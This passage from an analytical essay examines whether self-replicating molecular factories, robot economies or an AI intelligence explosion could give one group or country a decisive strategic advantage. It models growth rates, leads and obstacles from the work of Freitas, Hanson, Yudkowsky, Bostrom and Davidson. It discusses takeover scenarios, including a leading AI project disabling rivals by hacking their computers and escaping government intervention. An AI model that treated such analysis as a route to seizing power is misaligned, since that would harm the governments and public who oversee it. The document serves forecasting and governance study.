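Even a ratio of 128 may matter little at first. If each group starts with a 10-kilogram factory that doubles daily, a leader with a one-week head start has 1,280 kilograms of factories when its rival has 10. A country with an air force has no reason to surrender to a group with so little machinery. The leader must keep doubling its factories until its new weapons outmatch everything its rivals already own, and it must do so before they notice and bomb its factories.

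Energy may be the first limit on growth. Drexler has estimated that straightforward molecular manufacturing would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. At that rate, a one-gigawatt power station could support the production of about 860 tonnes of new machinery a day. A group that started with 10 kilograms of machinery and doubled it daily would reach this limit in a little over two weeks, after which it would add the same amount each day instead of doubling.

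If the leader's rival has a similar power station and is a week behind, the ratio of their stocks falls from 128 to about 8 by the time the rival reaches the limit too. By day 100 it is about 1.09. The leader therefore has a few weeks to use its advantage, unless it can take its rival's power station or build many more of its own. Solar panels would help, but making a million tonnes of machinery a day would require panels covering an area about the size of Belgium, which would be hard to build in secret. This assumes that the panels yield 40 watts per square metre on average.

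The formula also assumes that both groups' factories copy themselves equally fast. If the leader's stock doubles every two days and the rival's doubles every day, a one-week lead gives the leader about 11 times as much stock when the rival starts, but the rival catches up a week later. The first group to build a self-copying factory could therefore easily lose to a later group whose design copies itself faster.

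### How fast could the machines copy themselves?

The best-known estimates come from Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who studied how quickly runaway machines could consume the living world. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) starts from a minimal machine of about 70 million atoms with two robotic arms. If each arm places about a million atoms or small molecules a second, the machine needs perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. Drexler estimated about 1,000 seconds for a general-purpose molecular manufacturing system, and the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. Freitas considers a one-second copying time but thinks it is probably unachievable because the arms would overheat and make too many errors.

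A microscopic machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could in theory convert the whole biosphere into copies of itself in about two hours. Freitas gives several reasons why it would take far longer. Living things contain little sulphur compared with what existing designs need, which could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Machines drifting on the wind from a single starting point would need more than three weeks to get round the Earth. Waste heat is the tightest limit. Machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish, and working faster would make them easier to detect.

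People have long cited one of his results in arguments about takeover, usually as the claim that replicators could spread across the Earth in two days. The claim seems to come from his case of airborne machines that use sunlight and carbon from the air. Each would be about half a micrometre across and copy itself in about 46 minutes, so after two days there would be enough of them to block out the sun.

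The two-day figure depends on generous assumptions. Freitas leaves out the time the machines would take to disperse, so the figure holds only if somebody releases them all over the world at the start. He also uses a formula for continuous growth, in which each part of an unfinished machine starts work as soon as it exists. Elsewhere he says it will usually be preferable to finish a machine before putting it to work, which would raise the figure to nearly three days. More importantly, nobody has designed such a machine. It would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and Freitas says this would be very difficult.

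These estimates are also for machines that only make more of themselves. A group that wants to rule the world needs machines that can also make aircraft, sensors and prisons, and a general-purpose factory has many more parts to copy. Still, the calculations show that chemistry alone doesn't rule out doubling times of hours. Limits on energy, heat and materials probably matter more than the speed of a robotic arm.

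Freitas concludes that defenders could catch a runaway swarm early by watching for heat and sampling the soil, air and sea. In his analysis, they have an advantage because disabling a machine takes less energy than building one, and because they can stockpile defensive machines beforehand. However, he assumes that the defenders' technology is as good as the attackers'. That is reasonable for a terrorist attack in a world where everybody has molecular factories, but in the takeover argument the leader's rivals don't have them yet.

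### A factory that absorbs its own supply chain

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, asked why no group had ever used computers to take over the world. Engineers use computers to design better computers, so we might have expected the leading group to keep pulling further ahead. Part of his answer was that every computing group depends on others. He was thinking of Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing. A group that writes excellent software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. It can't improve the chips or cut the price of the electricity, so its improvements build on each other only within the small part of the supply chain it owns.

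A group with a mature molecular factory would control nearly all of its own supply chain. Any carbon atom is as good as any other of the same kind, so Yudkowsky compared the natural environment to an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts. If the factory could also make solar cells, the group would have its own energy. It could then improve every stage of production itself and grow at its own pace, cut off from the world economy.

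He illustrated this by imagining two technologies sent back in time. He doubted that even the Soviet Union could have used a modern computer sent to 1950 to conquer the world, because nobody then could make the chips to build another. But he thought someone who received a future molecular factory, along with designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria, might succeed, because the factory could make the equipment they needed.

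Nobody will receive a molecular factory from the future with a full library of designs, so Yudkowsky considered a more realistic race in which a hundred groups are working on replicators and one succeeds a week before the others. He gave several reasons why a week's lead probably wouldn't be enough, even if replicators can spread around the world in two days.

To rule, a small group with self-replicating factories would still need weapons, surveillance and some way of giving orders, all of which take a great deal of design. A new factory doesn't help with that unless somebody has already published tested weapon designs that it can build. Finding faults would take even longer. Yudkowsky admired Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for its cautious assumptions, except for the assumption that a broken component fails visibly, at once and without side effects. It takes millions of programmers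 to make software do what people want, even though they have complete control over every bit in a computer.

A country that lost the race to build replicators would still have its thermonuclear missiles, and crude early nanotechnology would be no defence against them.

His most interesting objection is that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. By the time one country has machines that copy themselves from raw soil and air, others probably have machines that copy themselves from prepared chemicals, so no country suddenly becomes the only one with self-replication.

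The missing 1% can limit how fast the group grows. Suppose that each new factory needs one imported chip and that the supplier will sell 100 chips a day. The group can then add at most 100 factories a day, however fast everything else is. A stock of 1,000 factories takes at least ten days to double, and a stock of 10,000 takes at least a hundred. Growth is therefore steady rather than exponential, and the supplier can stop it by refusing to sell more chips.

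But the group could buy its chips in advance. If each factory needs one chip and weighs 10 kilograms, a million chips would be enough for a single factory to double about 20 times, making 10,000 tonnes of factories. Needing outside parts is therefore a serious obstacle only if the parts are bulky, perishable or hard to buy without attracting attention. Chips are none of these, unless governments track their sale. Reagents that go off within a week would be much harder to hoard.

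Yudkowsky was eventually willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop gradually, without giving any single state, let alone a small group, a sudden advantage. He warned that this scenario also depends on many details, any of which could be wrong. He was more confident that races become less stable as producers take over their suppliers' work. Today, a laboratory that announces a 50% better battery still needs years to build the factories to produce it. If molecular factories could rebuild everything at once, a defence minister might have five minutes before every enemy weapon had the new battery. He thought races would be even less stable if the group had also automated its research.

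### What the world division of labour is worth

The economist Robin Hanson had challenged the idea of a self-sufficient factory nine years earlier. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argues that futurists share a bias. People evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, so we tend to picture future factories, space colonies and intelligent machines as just as self-sufficient. But modern people are rich because they depend on one another. A firm that makes one kind of valve for the whole world gets better at making it than any village could.

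Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought living things make self-replication look easier than it is, because evolution builds it into all of them, even single cells.

Hanson makes two points about molecular manufacturing. The first is that its direct savings would be too small to let a group take over the world. When he wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP, and manufacturing equipment for about 5%. Precise control of atoms would directly make only the equipment cheaper. If the equipment became free and nothing else changed, the economy would save about 5% of its output.

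Hanson also argues that a factory that makes anything on command, which he calls a "genie", needs much more than control of atoms. It has to work out how to build any design, check the quality, dispose of the waste and recover from its mistakes, all without workers. He thought this would take artificial intelligence far beyond anything available in 1999.

The GDP figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure what people currently spend on manufacturing. Most people in rich countries would rather spend extra money on housing and health care than on another refrigerator, but a group that wants to conquer its neighbours might want 100,000 drones. A collapse in the price of drones would be worth far more to that group than 5% of GDP suggests.

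Hanson grants that self-sufficiency is physically possible but claims that people won't choose it, because a group that trades can always do more than an equally capable group that doesn't. This seems right for most people. But a group planning to seize power may accept being much poorer if nobody can then stop it by refusing to sell. North Korea has lived with something like this trade-off for decades, although it still relies on China for oil. A group seizing power has to produce enough weapons before its rivals catch up, even if its goods cost more to make than they would on the world market.

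His argument is stronger before anyone has a self-sufficient factory. A small group that cuts itself off from the world's laboratories and toolmakers will probably be the last to develop one. The first to do so is therefore likely to be a group with many suppliers and partners, any of whom might learn what it is doing or copy its work.

### When the advantage would be sudden

Hanson did not rule out a sudden advantage. His *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes five possible worlds, each with a stronger assumption than the one before. In the first, manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. In the second, general-purpose manufacturing plants replace specialised ones. In the third, there are small automated plants in or near people's homes. In the fourth, these plants are so cheap that they stand idle most of the time, as home computers do. In the fifth and most radical, a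 plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

He says self-reproduction could give the first commercial or military power to achieve it a large, sudden and destabilising cost advantage. How sudden depends partly on the copying time and the lead, the two quantities in the formula above. It also depends on whether anyone has designs for products that take advantage of the lower costs. Yudkowsky makes a similar point, that factories are not much use to a would-be ruler without weapon designs.

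How much self-replication would help a small group depends on what production cost just before it arrived. A machine that copied itself would add little if the world already had idle home factories, because rivals could already make almost anything cheaply. It would change far more in today's economy, where a new car factory costs billions. A small group therefore has its best chance if self-replication arrives early and unexpectedly. Hanson considered the radical scenarios less likely than the mild ones, which fits his view that technologies tend to arrive in stages.

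### Two states with the same machines

A state can gain a dangerous lead over an enemy with equally good technology by starting to build first. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland imagines two roughly equal powers that both have replicators but have built few weapons with them. If a stock of replicators doubles in as little as 15 minutes, each generation of delay roughly halves a country's forces relative to its enemy's. A government that takes two hours to notice the build-up and respond falls eight generations behind, leaving its enemy with about 256 times its forces.

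Under those conditions, each government would feel pressure to start building before the other did, and then to attack while it was ahead. Gubrud thinks even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. The danger would be greatest in the oceans and in space, where swarms of small weapons from both sides would mix closely. An attacker that struck everywhere at once could destroy much of the enemy's force before the order to fire back arrived.

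Gubrud's 15-minute doubling time is an optimistic figure for a mature technology, and he expects early systems to be slower and to need special facilities. If doubling took a week, a side that started two hours late would be less than 1% behind. Slow replication would therefore remove most of the instability, so the doubling time matters as much to keeping the peace as to a group's chances of conquest.

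He also doubts that any single nation will get far enough ahead to dominate. Early work is very expensive and latecomers can repeat it for much less, so he thinks even an all-out national effort would gain a lead of at most a few years. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* presents a similar scenario, with Japan first, Europe second and the United States catching up from third. Nuclear weapons would deter an attack until nanotechnology was very refined. By then, Gubrud suggests, insect-sized machines might quietly disable an enemy's missiles in their silos, while deep shelters protected the attacker's own population. But a country that feared this could build more warheads and hide them better with existing technology.

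IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* adds that trade and nuclear deterrence have both helped to prevent another world war, and that countries would lose the restraint of trade if they became self-sufficient, while new weapons would weaken deterrence. The evidence on trade is mixed, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before going to war in 1914, but a government that needs nothing from its neighbours still has one less reason to keep the peace with them.

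Gubrud's argument supports the claim that nanotechnology would make war more likely much better than it supports the claim that nanotechnology would let a small group rule the world. In his scenario, the competitors are large states with armies, territory and nuclear weapons. A small group could still win if it controlled one of those states, but it would first have to seize that state.

### Whether anyone can build one

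All of this assumes that molecular factories are possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said that self-replicating assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a chemical reaction involves between five and fifteen atoms in a space too small to fit all the robotic "fingers" needed to control them. He added that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off in the right place.

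Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reply that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can hold one still and move the other with a single tip. Experimenters had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with a needle fine enough to move single atoms. Freitas and Merkle also point to the ribosome, which builds proteins precisely despite any problem with fat or sticky fingers. Both men design the kind of machine Smalley attacked, so they are not neutral, but their case seems stronger than his on these two points.

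The ribosome is weaker evidence for self-replicating nanotechnology than proponents suggest, because it makes only proteins and works in water. In a published debate with Drexler in 2003, Smalley pointed out that living things can't make steel or silicon crystals, and asked how an enzyme-based machine would do so. Drexler answered that his factories would use mechanical devices rather than enzymes, but nobody had built those devices.

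A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006. Drexler welcomes its report as the first competent judgment in 20 years. He quotes the committee as finding that speeds, error rates and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee called for experiments, which is less than an endorsement.

Predictions of when the technology would arrive have been inaccurate. Freitas and Merkle noted that 45 years passed between the first hand-operated model of a self-copying machine, made of blocks in 1957, and the first fully automatic one, made of Lego in 2002. Researchers first assembled a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas in the early 1970s. Freitas and Merkle added 45 years to that date and suggested that the first molecular assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. As of October 2026, no laboratory has announced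 one.

Researchers can place atoms precisely, but only a few at a time. In 1989 IBM scientists spelled out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a small quantum processor made by positioning phosphorus atoms in silicon, using instruments similar to IBM's. At one atom per second, building a single copy of Freitas's minimal replicator would take more than two years, and placing ten kilograms of carbon would take about a billion times the age of the universe. A machine that copied itself would solve this problem, but someone would have to build the first one.

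Progress has been faster with biological materials. Researchers now routinely design new proteins on computers, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and they can fold DNA into shapes of a million atoms or more. Drexler suggested in 2006 that DNA frameworks and engineered proteins could lead step by step to molecular factories. These materials may instead lead to machines that look more like living cells than mechanical devices. Such machines could copy themselves, but they would probably need water, nutrients and mild temperatures, and they wouldn't produce heavy weapons such as tanks.

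### Robot factories

A group might become self-sufficient without any new chemistry if robots did all the work in ordinary mines, power stations and factories. Any large industrial country already comes close to replicating its own industry, since its factories can make most of what factories are made of, but it needs millions of workers to do so. If AI systems could run the machines and robots could do the manual work, its industry would be able to replicate itself without them.

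In 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought called the result an *industrial explosion*. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers more productively. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and robot factories. They estimate that this robot economy could double about once a year with today's physical technology and fully automated thinking. They think nanotechnology might eventually shorten the doubling time to weeks or days.

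A one-year doubling time would be much faster than the roughly 15 years Hanson estimated for the twentieth-century world economy. But it would do little for a group with a short lead. A week's lead gives an advantage of about 1%, and a year's lead only doubles the stock. The group would need to stay ahead for seven years to get the 128-to-1 advantage that daily doubling yields in a week, and in that time its rivals could buy or steal the same robots. The group could do better if it started with far more industry than anyone else, or if its robots improved quickly enough to shorten the doubling time.

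Existing robot factories are far from self-sufficient. Freitas and Merkle describe a Japanese factory, opened by Fujitsu Fanuc in 1998, in which large robots assembled about 1,000 smaller robots a year with little human help. The robots started from finished parts made elsewhere. Advanced chips would probably be the hardest parts for a group to make itself. Chipmakers rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which buys components from thousands of suppliers. A group could hoard enough chips for many robots, as it could for molecular factories, but it would have more trouble hoarding enough for the data centres that controlled the robots.

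AI weakens part of Hanson's case. He said that a genie factory would need automation far beyond what existed in 1999, and AI that could diagnose faults, plan production and manage waste would provide it. The same AI might also design and test weapons, work that Yudkowsky thought would hold back the first owner of a replicator. But the group would still need copper, land and sunlight, and satellites could still detect its mines.

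Robot factories would probably help rulers more than outsiders. A molecular factory might fit in a basement, but a robot economy needs a large territory and several years without being attacked. A company building one would need a government's permission and its army's protection. A government would already have both, and once the robots were running, it would depend on the loyalty of far fewer miners, lorry drivers and factory workers.

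## Advanced AI and whether one project can outrun the rest

If robot factories double once a year, a company a few months ahead of its rivals gains very little. Software can improve much faster than factories, and a developer can copy a finished AI system onto more computers in minutes. AI systems can also help with the research that produces better ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and called the result an *intelligence explosion*. If one AI project (a company or government programme building the most capable systems) went through an intelligence explosion before its rivals, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage.

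### From a fast takeoff to world domination

Bostrom set out this argument in *Superintelligence*. He used the word *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or longer. He described its speed with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

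*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom calls the *crossover*, the AI starts to contribute more of this effort than everybody else does. From then on, each improvement to the system increases the effort that goes into improving it further, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as the effort.

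Whether one project can outrun the rest depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. In the technology races Bostrom looked at, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. The first American satellite, for example, went up four months after Sputnik. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts thirty years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

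In a moderate takeoff, one project may or may not outrun the rest. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and another three months to reach superintelligence. A rival six months behind would still be three months short of the crossover when the leader finished. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, because it could disable the rival project before it caught up.

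Three months is very little time to build an army, but the leader might not need one yet. It would only have to stop one or two other AI projects, perhaps by breaking into their computers, and could then spend years building up economic and military power. But governments with nuclear weapons could still bomb or seize the leader's data centres, so it would have to avoid alarming them throughout those years or find a defence against such an attack.

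### Smooth ground, steep slopes and cliffs

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated online whether one AI project could pull away from the rest. In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. On smooth ground, rivals stay close together even if they share nothing, because no single advance is worth much. On a steep slope, a project that keeps its discoveries to itself could leave the others behind, but rivals that trade and share can stay level. At a cliff, one advance puts its owner so far ahead so quickly that ordinary sharing can't keep the others level.

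Yudkowsky thought AI had thresholds beyond which a lead becomes decisive. He called a technology *winner-take-all* if, other things equal, it gives one local group the option of becoming a singleton. Hanson asked him to place this property on a continuum with familiar technologies and then argue that AI had it. Whether there is a threshold matters because if a leader's advantage grows steeply but without one, rivals can still choose to share, and their expectations about one another help decide whether anyone wins outright.

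Yudkowsky's main reason was recursion. Evolution improved human brains, and human brains improved technology, but neither process redesigned itself, as an AI that rewrites its own thinking would. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his prediction that such a process should "peter out rapidly as improvements fail to yield further improvements, or else go FOOM". He thought diminishing returns were very unlikely to have exactly the strength needed for steady growth. According to a passage in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he used "FOOM" to mean a jump within weeks or hours to an AI that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop.

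The mathematics partly supports him, because steady growth is a knife-edge case when resources are fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks how much faster improvements to AI algorithms arrive when the algorithms are 1% more efficient, with the number of human researchers and computing power held fixed. Growth fizzles out if improvements arrive less than 1% faster, accelerates if they arrive more than 1% faster, and is steadily exponential only if the figure is exactly 1%.

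In practice, companies rarely keep their resources fixed. Cunningham and colleagues note that the figure is well below 1% in industries from farming to semiconductors, and that steady progress in these industries takes ever more research. AI companies have also been adding people and chips every year. A figure slightly above 1% would make progress accelerate, but possibly only gradually. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to expect fully automated research to either fizzle out or accelerate, but a much weaker reason to expect the acceleration to take only weeks.

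### What makes a lead large or small

Hanson opened the debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes a set of tools that improve one another and keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this. By 1968 Engelbart's team had working versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and it used its own tools to build better ones. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anybody. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

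He then asked what determines how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the second best, and listed about fifteen factors. One is *lumpiness*, the degree to which quality depends on a few crucial choices. Whoever gets those right can be far ahead, whereas the effects of thousands of small choices tend to average out. *Information leaks* let followers copy the best design, and shared standards make a leaked design easier to use. *Interdependence* narrows leads because a winner that buys parts from others shares its gains with them. Leads widen when past wins make future wins easier, or when the first to grab a valuable resource can easily defend it.

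With more competitors, the best is closer to the second best but further above the average. A crowded field therefore makes a single winner less likely, but it doesn't help a country whose AI industry is average.

A large, sudden advance in AI can give one project a lead, but leaks can reduce that lead. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that got better answers by reasoning for longer before it replied, which was a fairly large advance. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson thinks the announcement alone, with a graph of performance against computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI's announcement.

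Interdependence is also strong, since the leading projects rely on a few makers of advanced chips, most of which would rather sell to several customers than to one. But chips also fit Hanson's point about grabbing a resource first. Unlike an idea, a chip can't be used by two companies at the same time, so a leader that bought most of the world's supply would slow down everybody else. Yudkowsky made a similar point about *exclusivity*. Many people can use a good design, but an AI that took over the internet's badly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

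Hanson's historical evidence is mixed. He notes that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, an extreme case of one winner. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, which he attributes largely to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's factors but gave most weight to one of his own, *recursivity*, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't.

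### How a four-month lag becomes a large gap

A little calculus shows why recursivity could matter so much. Let x be the amount of research that a project's AI systems can do, and suppose that a rival follows the same path L months behind. If x grows exponentially at a rate g, the leader's x is always e^(gL) times its rival's, just as the ratio between two stocks of self-copying factories stays constant if both double at the same speed.

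*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, roughly estimates that more computing power, better algorithms and better use of finished models together amount to a more than thirtyfold increase in effective training compute each year. At thirtyfold, a rival who stays four months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute. That is a big difference, but the ratio stays the same over time.

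Now suppose that capability speeds up its own growth:

dx/dt = x^(1+a).

If a is zero, this is exponential growth again. If a is positive, the growth rate rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1+a) and integrating gives

x = (a(t* − t))^(−1/a),

where t* is the date at which x would become infinite. The rival's capability is what the leader's was L months earlier, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

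((t* + L − t) / (t* − t))^(1/a).

The table gives this factor for a four-month lag.

| Time before t* | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.8 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.67 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 25 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 1 week | 340 | 18 | 4.3 |
| 1 day | 15,000 | 120 | 11 |

The gap is larger when a is smaller because the growth rate at any moment is 1/(a(t* − t)). At the same distance from t*, a project with a smaller a therefore grows faster.

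The rival stays four months behind throughout, and the gap grows only because much more happens in four months near the end. With a = 1, the leader reaches a tenfold lead only in the last two weeks before t*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation is least believable near t*, where it gives the largest gaps.

However, a limit to growth doesn't close the gap immediately. Take a = 1 and suppose that capability stops growing once it reaches 100 times the level the leader had twelve months before t*. The leader reaches this ceiling about four days before t*, when it is 34 times ahead. Three months later it is still about nine times ahead, and the rival draws level a month after that. The leader is therefore much more capable than anyone else for several months, but it has to use its advantage in that time.

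A modest difference in resources can matter more than the lag. Suppose the rival's capability grows twice as fast as the leader's would at the same level, perhaps because the rival has more chips. Twelve months before the leader's t*, the rival has three-quarters of the leader's capability but is eight months from its own t*, so it gets there four months before the leader.

### Leaks, bottlenecks and governments

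The calculation uses a fixed lag, but a leak can shorten it suddenly. A rival that steals a copy of the leader's finished model catches up immediately, at least until the leader builds the next one. Rivals can also train their own systems on the answers the leader's AI gives to paying customers, or hire people who know how the leader's AI works.

Automation might stop some of these leaks. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will fall sharply once AIs do all the research, since no human will know the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. The commenter adds that a project deeper into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack, and concludes that even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow the world. This assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes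 a severe trade embargo. It also seems to assume that the leader can keep its systems away from outsiders, which would mean giving up a lot of revenue.

Limits on computing power slow the leader down even if nothing leaks. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with the other 10% going to final training runs. A million automated researchers would soon be waiting for computers to run their experiments. Some better algorithms may also improve capability only at a larger scale. In an extreme case the paper describes, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms don't increase capability until the project gets more chips.

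Training and testing a new system also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines R as the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above one, a small gain in capability leads to larger gains later. However much research a project does, the gain can't grow by more than a factor of R in each development cycle. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, a small gain could double at most every six months. For an advantage to grow within weeks, the project would have to build and test new systems within weeks.

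Secrecy also hurts the leader by cutting the project off from other people's ideas. Suppose that for each gain one of two laboratories makes, it gets back 0.7 of a further gain through its own work and 0.5 through the other's. Sharing ideas then raises R from 0.7, where gains fade, to 1.2, where they grow.

Burtsev simulates both situations with three laboratories. When they share little, the gap between them slowly grows, and the leader takes 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. When they share a lot, the same step takes 2.8 years, even though they put in 20% less research effort. He chose these settings for illustration, so the exact times mean little. But the mechanism is Hanson's point about interdependence, and it means that a laboratory trying to win must either keep its discoveries secret and progress more slowly, or share them and have close rivals.

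Governments can hold a project back or help it stay ahead. They can seize a company, break it up or cut off its electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments can also widen a lead, as the United States has tried to do by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. A project with government support may therefore keep its lead much longer than its technology alone would allow.

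### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson considers a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. National economies have long grown roughly exponentially, so a country with eight times Britain's output tends to stay about eight times as large. He expects growth to accelerate once robots can do all the work of building more robots, although he notes that most economists disagree. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

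Davidson's equation for this is the one above with a = 1, except that the leader starts with more output instead of starting earlier. If one bloc has 60% of world output and another has 40%, the larger bloc's share reaches 75% three-quarters of the way to its t*, and 98% only when it is 99% of the way there. He thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything.

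Trade is the first obstacle Davidson considers. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so if the United States started with 25% of world output and stopped trading with the others, the rest of the world could outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. He must mean the ratio of one country's output to the rest of the world's, since eight times 25% would exceed 100%. Multiplying a ratio of 1 to 3 by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73% of world output.

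No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level in every country, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If the economy later doubled every year or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss. The leader might not need to stop trading, because its rivals would know that it could.

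Davidson is least sure about diffusion. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by American companies. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this could happen if a small group had already staged a coup, or if a US-led bloc tried to outgrow authoritarian countries.

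The members of such a bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid a split.

Davidson also considers whether one company could do it. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, or about $400 trillion by his estimate. If it began with $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. With the one-year doubling time he expects at first, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software. He still thinks success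 is unlikely, because the company would also have to keep the government from intervening while it built an industrial base larger than the government's.

In all of these scenarios, the value of a lead depends on what speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments to speed up less. Human decisions and institutions would mostly keep their present pace.

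America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb shows why it matters whether rivals speed up too. If everything had happened ten times as fast, including the Soviet programme, the monopoly would have lasted about five months and the Americans would have built the same number of bombs in that time. If only the American programme had sped up, the Americans would have had forty years' worth of weapons development before the first Soviet test. AI would probably speed up the copying of ideas along with their discovery, so leads in algorithms might shrink. But building a chip industry takes factories, permits and skilled workers, so a lead in chips could become worth far more than it is today. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

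### Whether AI research sustains itself yet

The growth model requires *a* to be above zero, meaning AI progress must accelerate even without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether this is already happening. Their condition requires the product of three quantities to exceed one: the return to research effort, the effect of better AI on that effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

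They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and put the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. One extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity needed to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely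 too high.

The result depends heavily on the first quantity. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that number and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If AI has only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range technical workers reported in a survey by the research organisation METR, the figure is about 4% per point, below both thresholds. The evidence so far leans slightly against a self-sustaining acceleration.

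AI systems are getting better at coding and at making decisions about AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit entire files on their own. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison of AI and human decisions about AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

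Running a research programme takes more than judging research decisions well. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says it is unclear how effectively self-improving systems can make frontier AI research more efficient. Two of the economics paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that progress might speed up and then fizzle out, but they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

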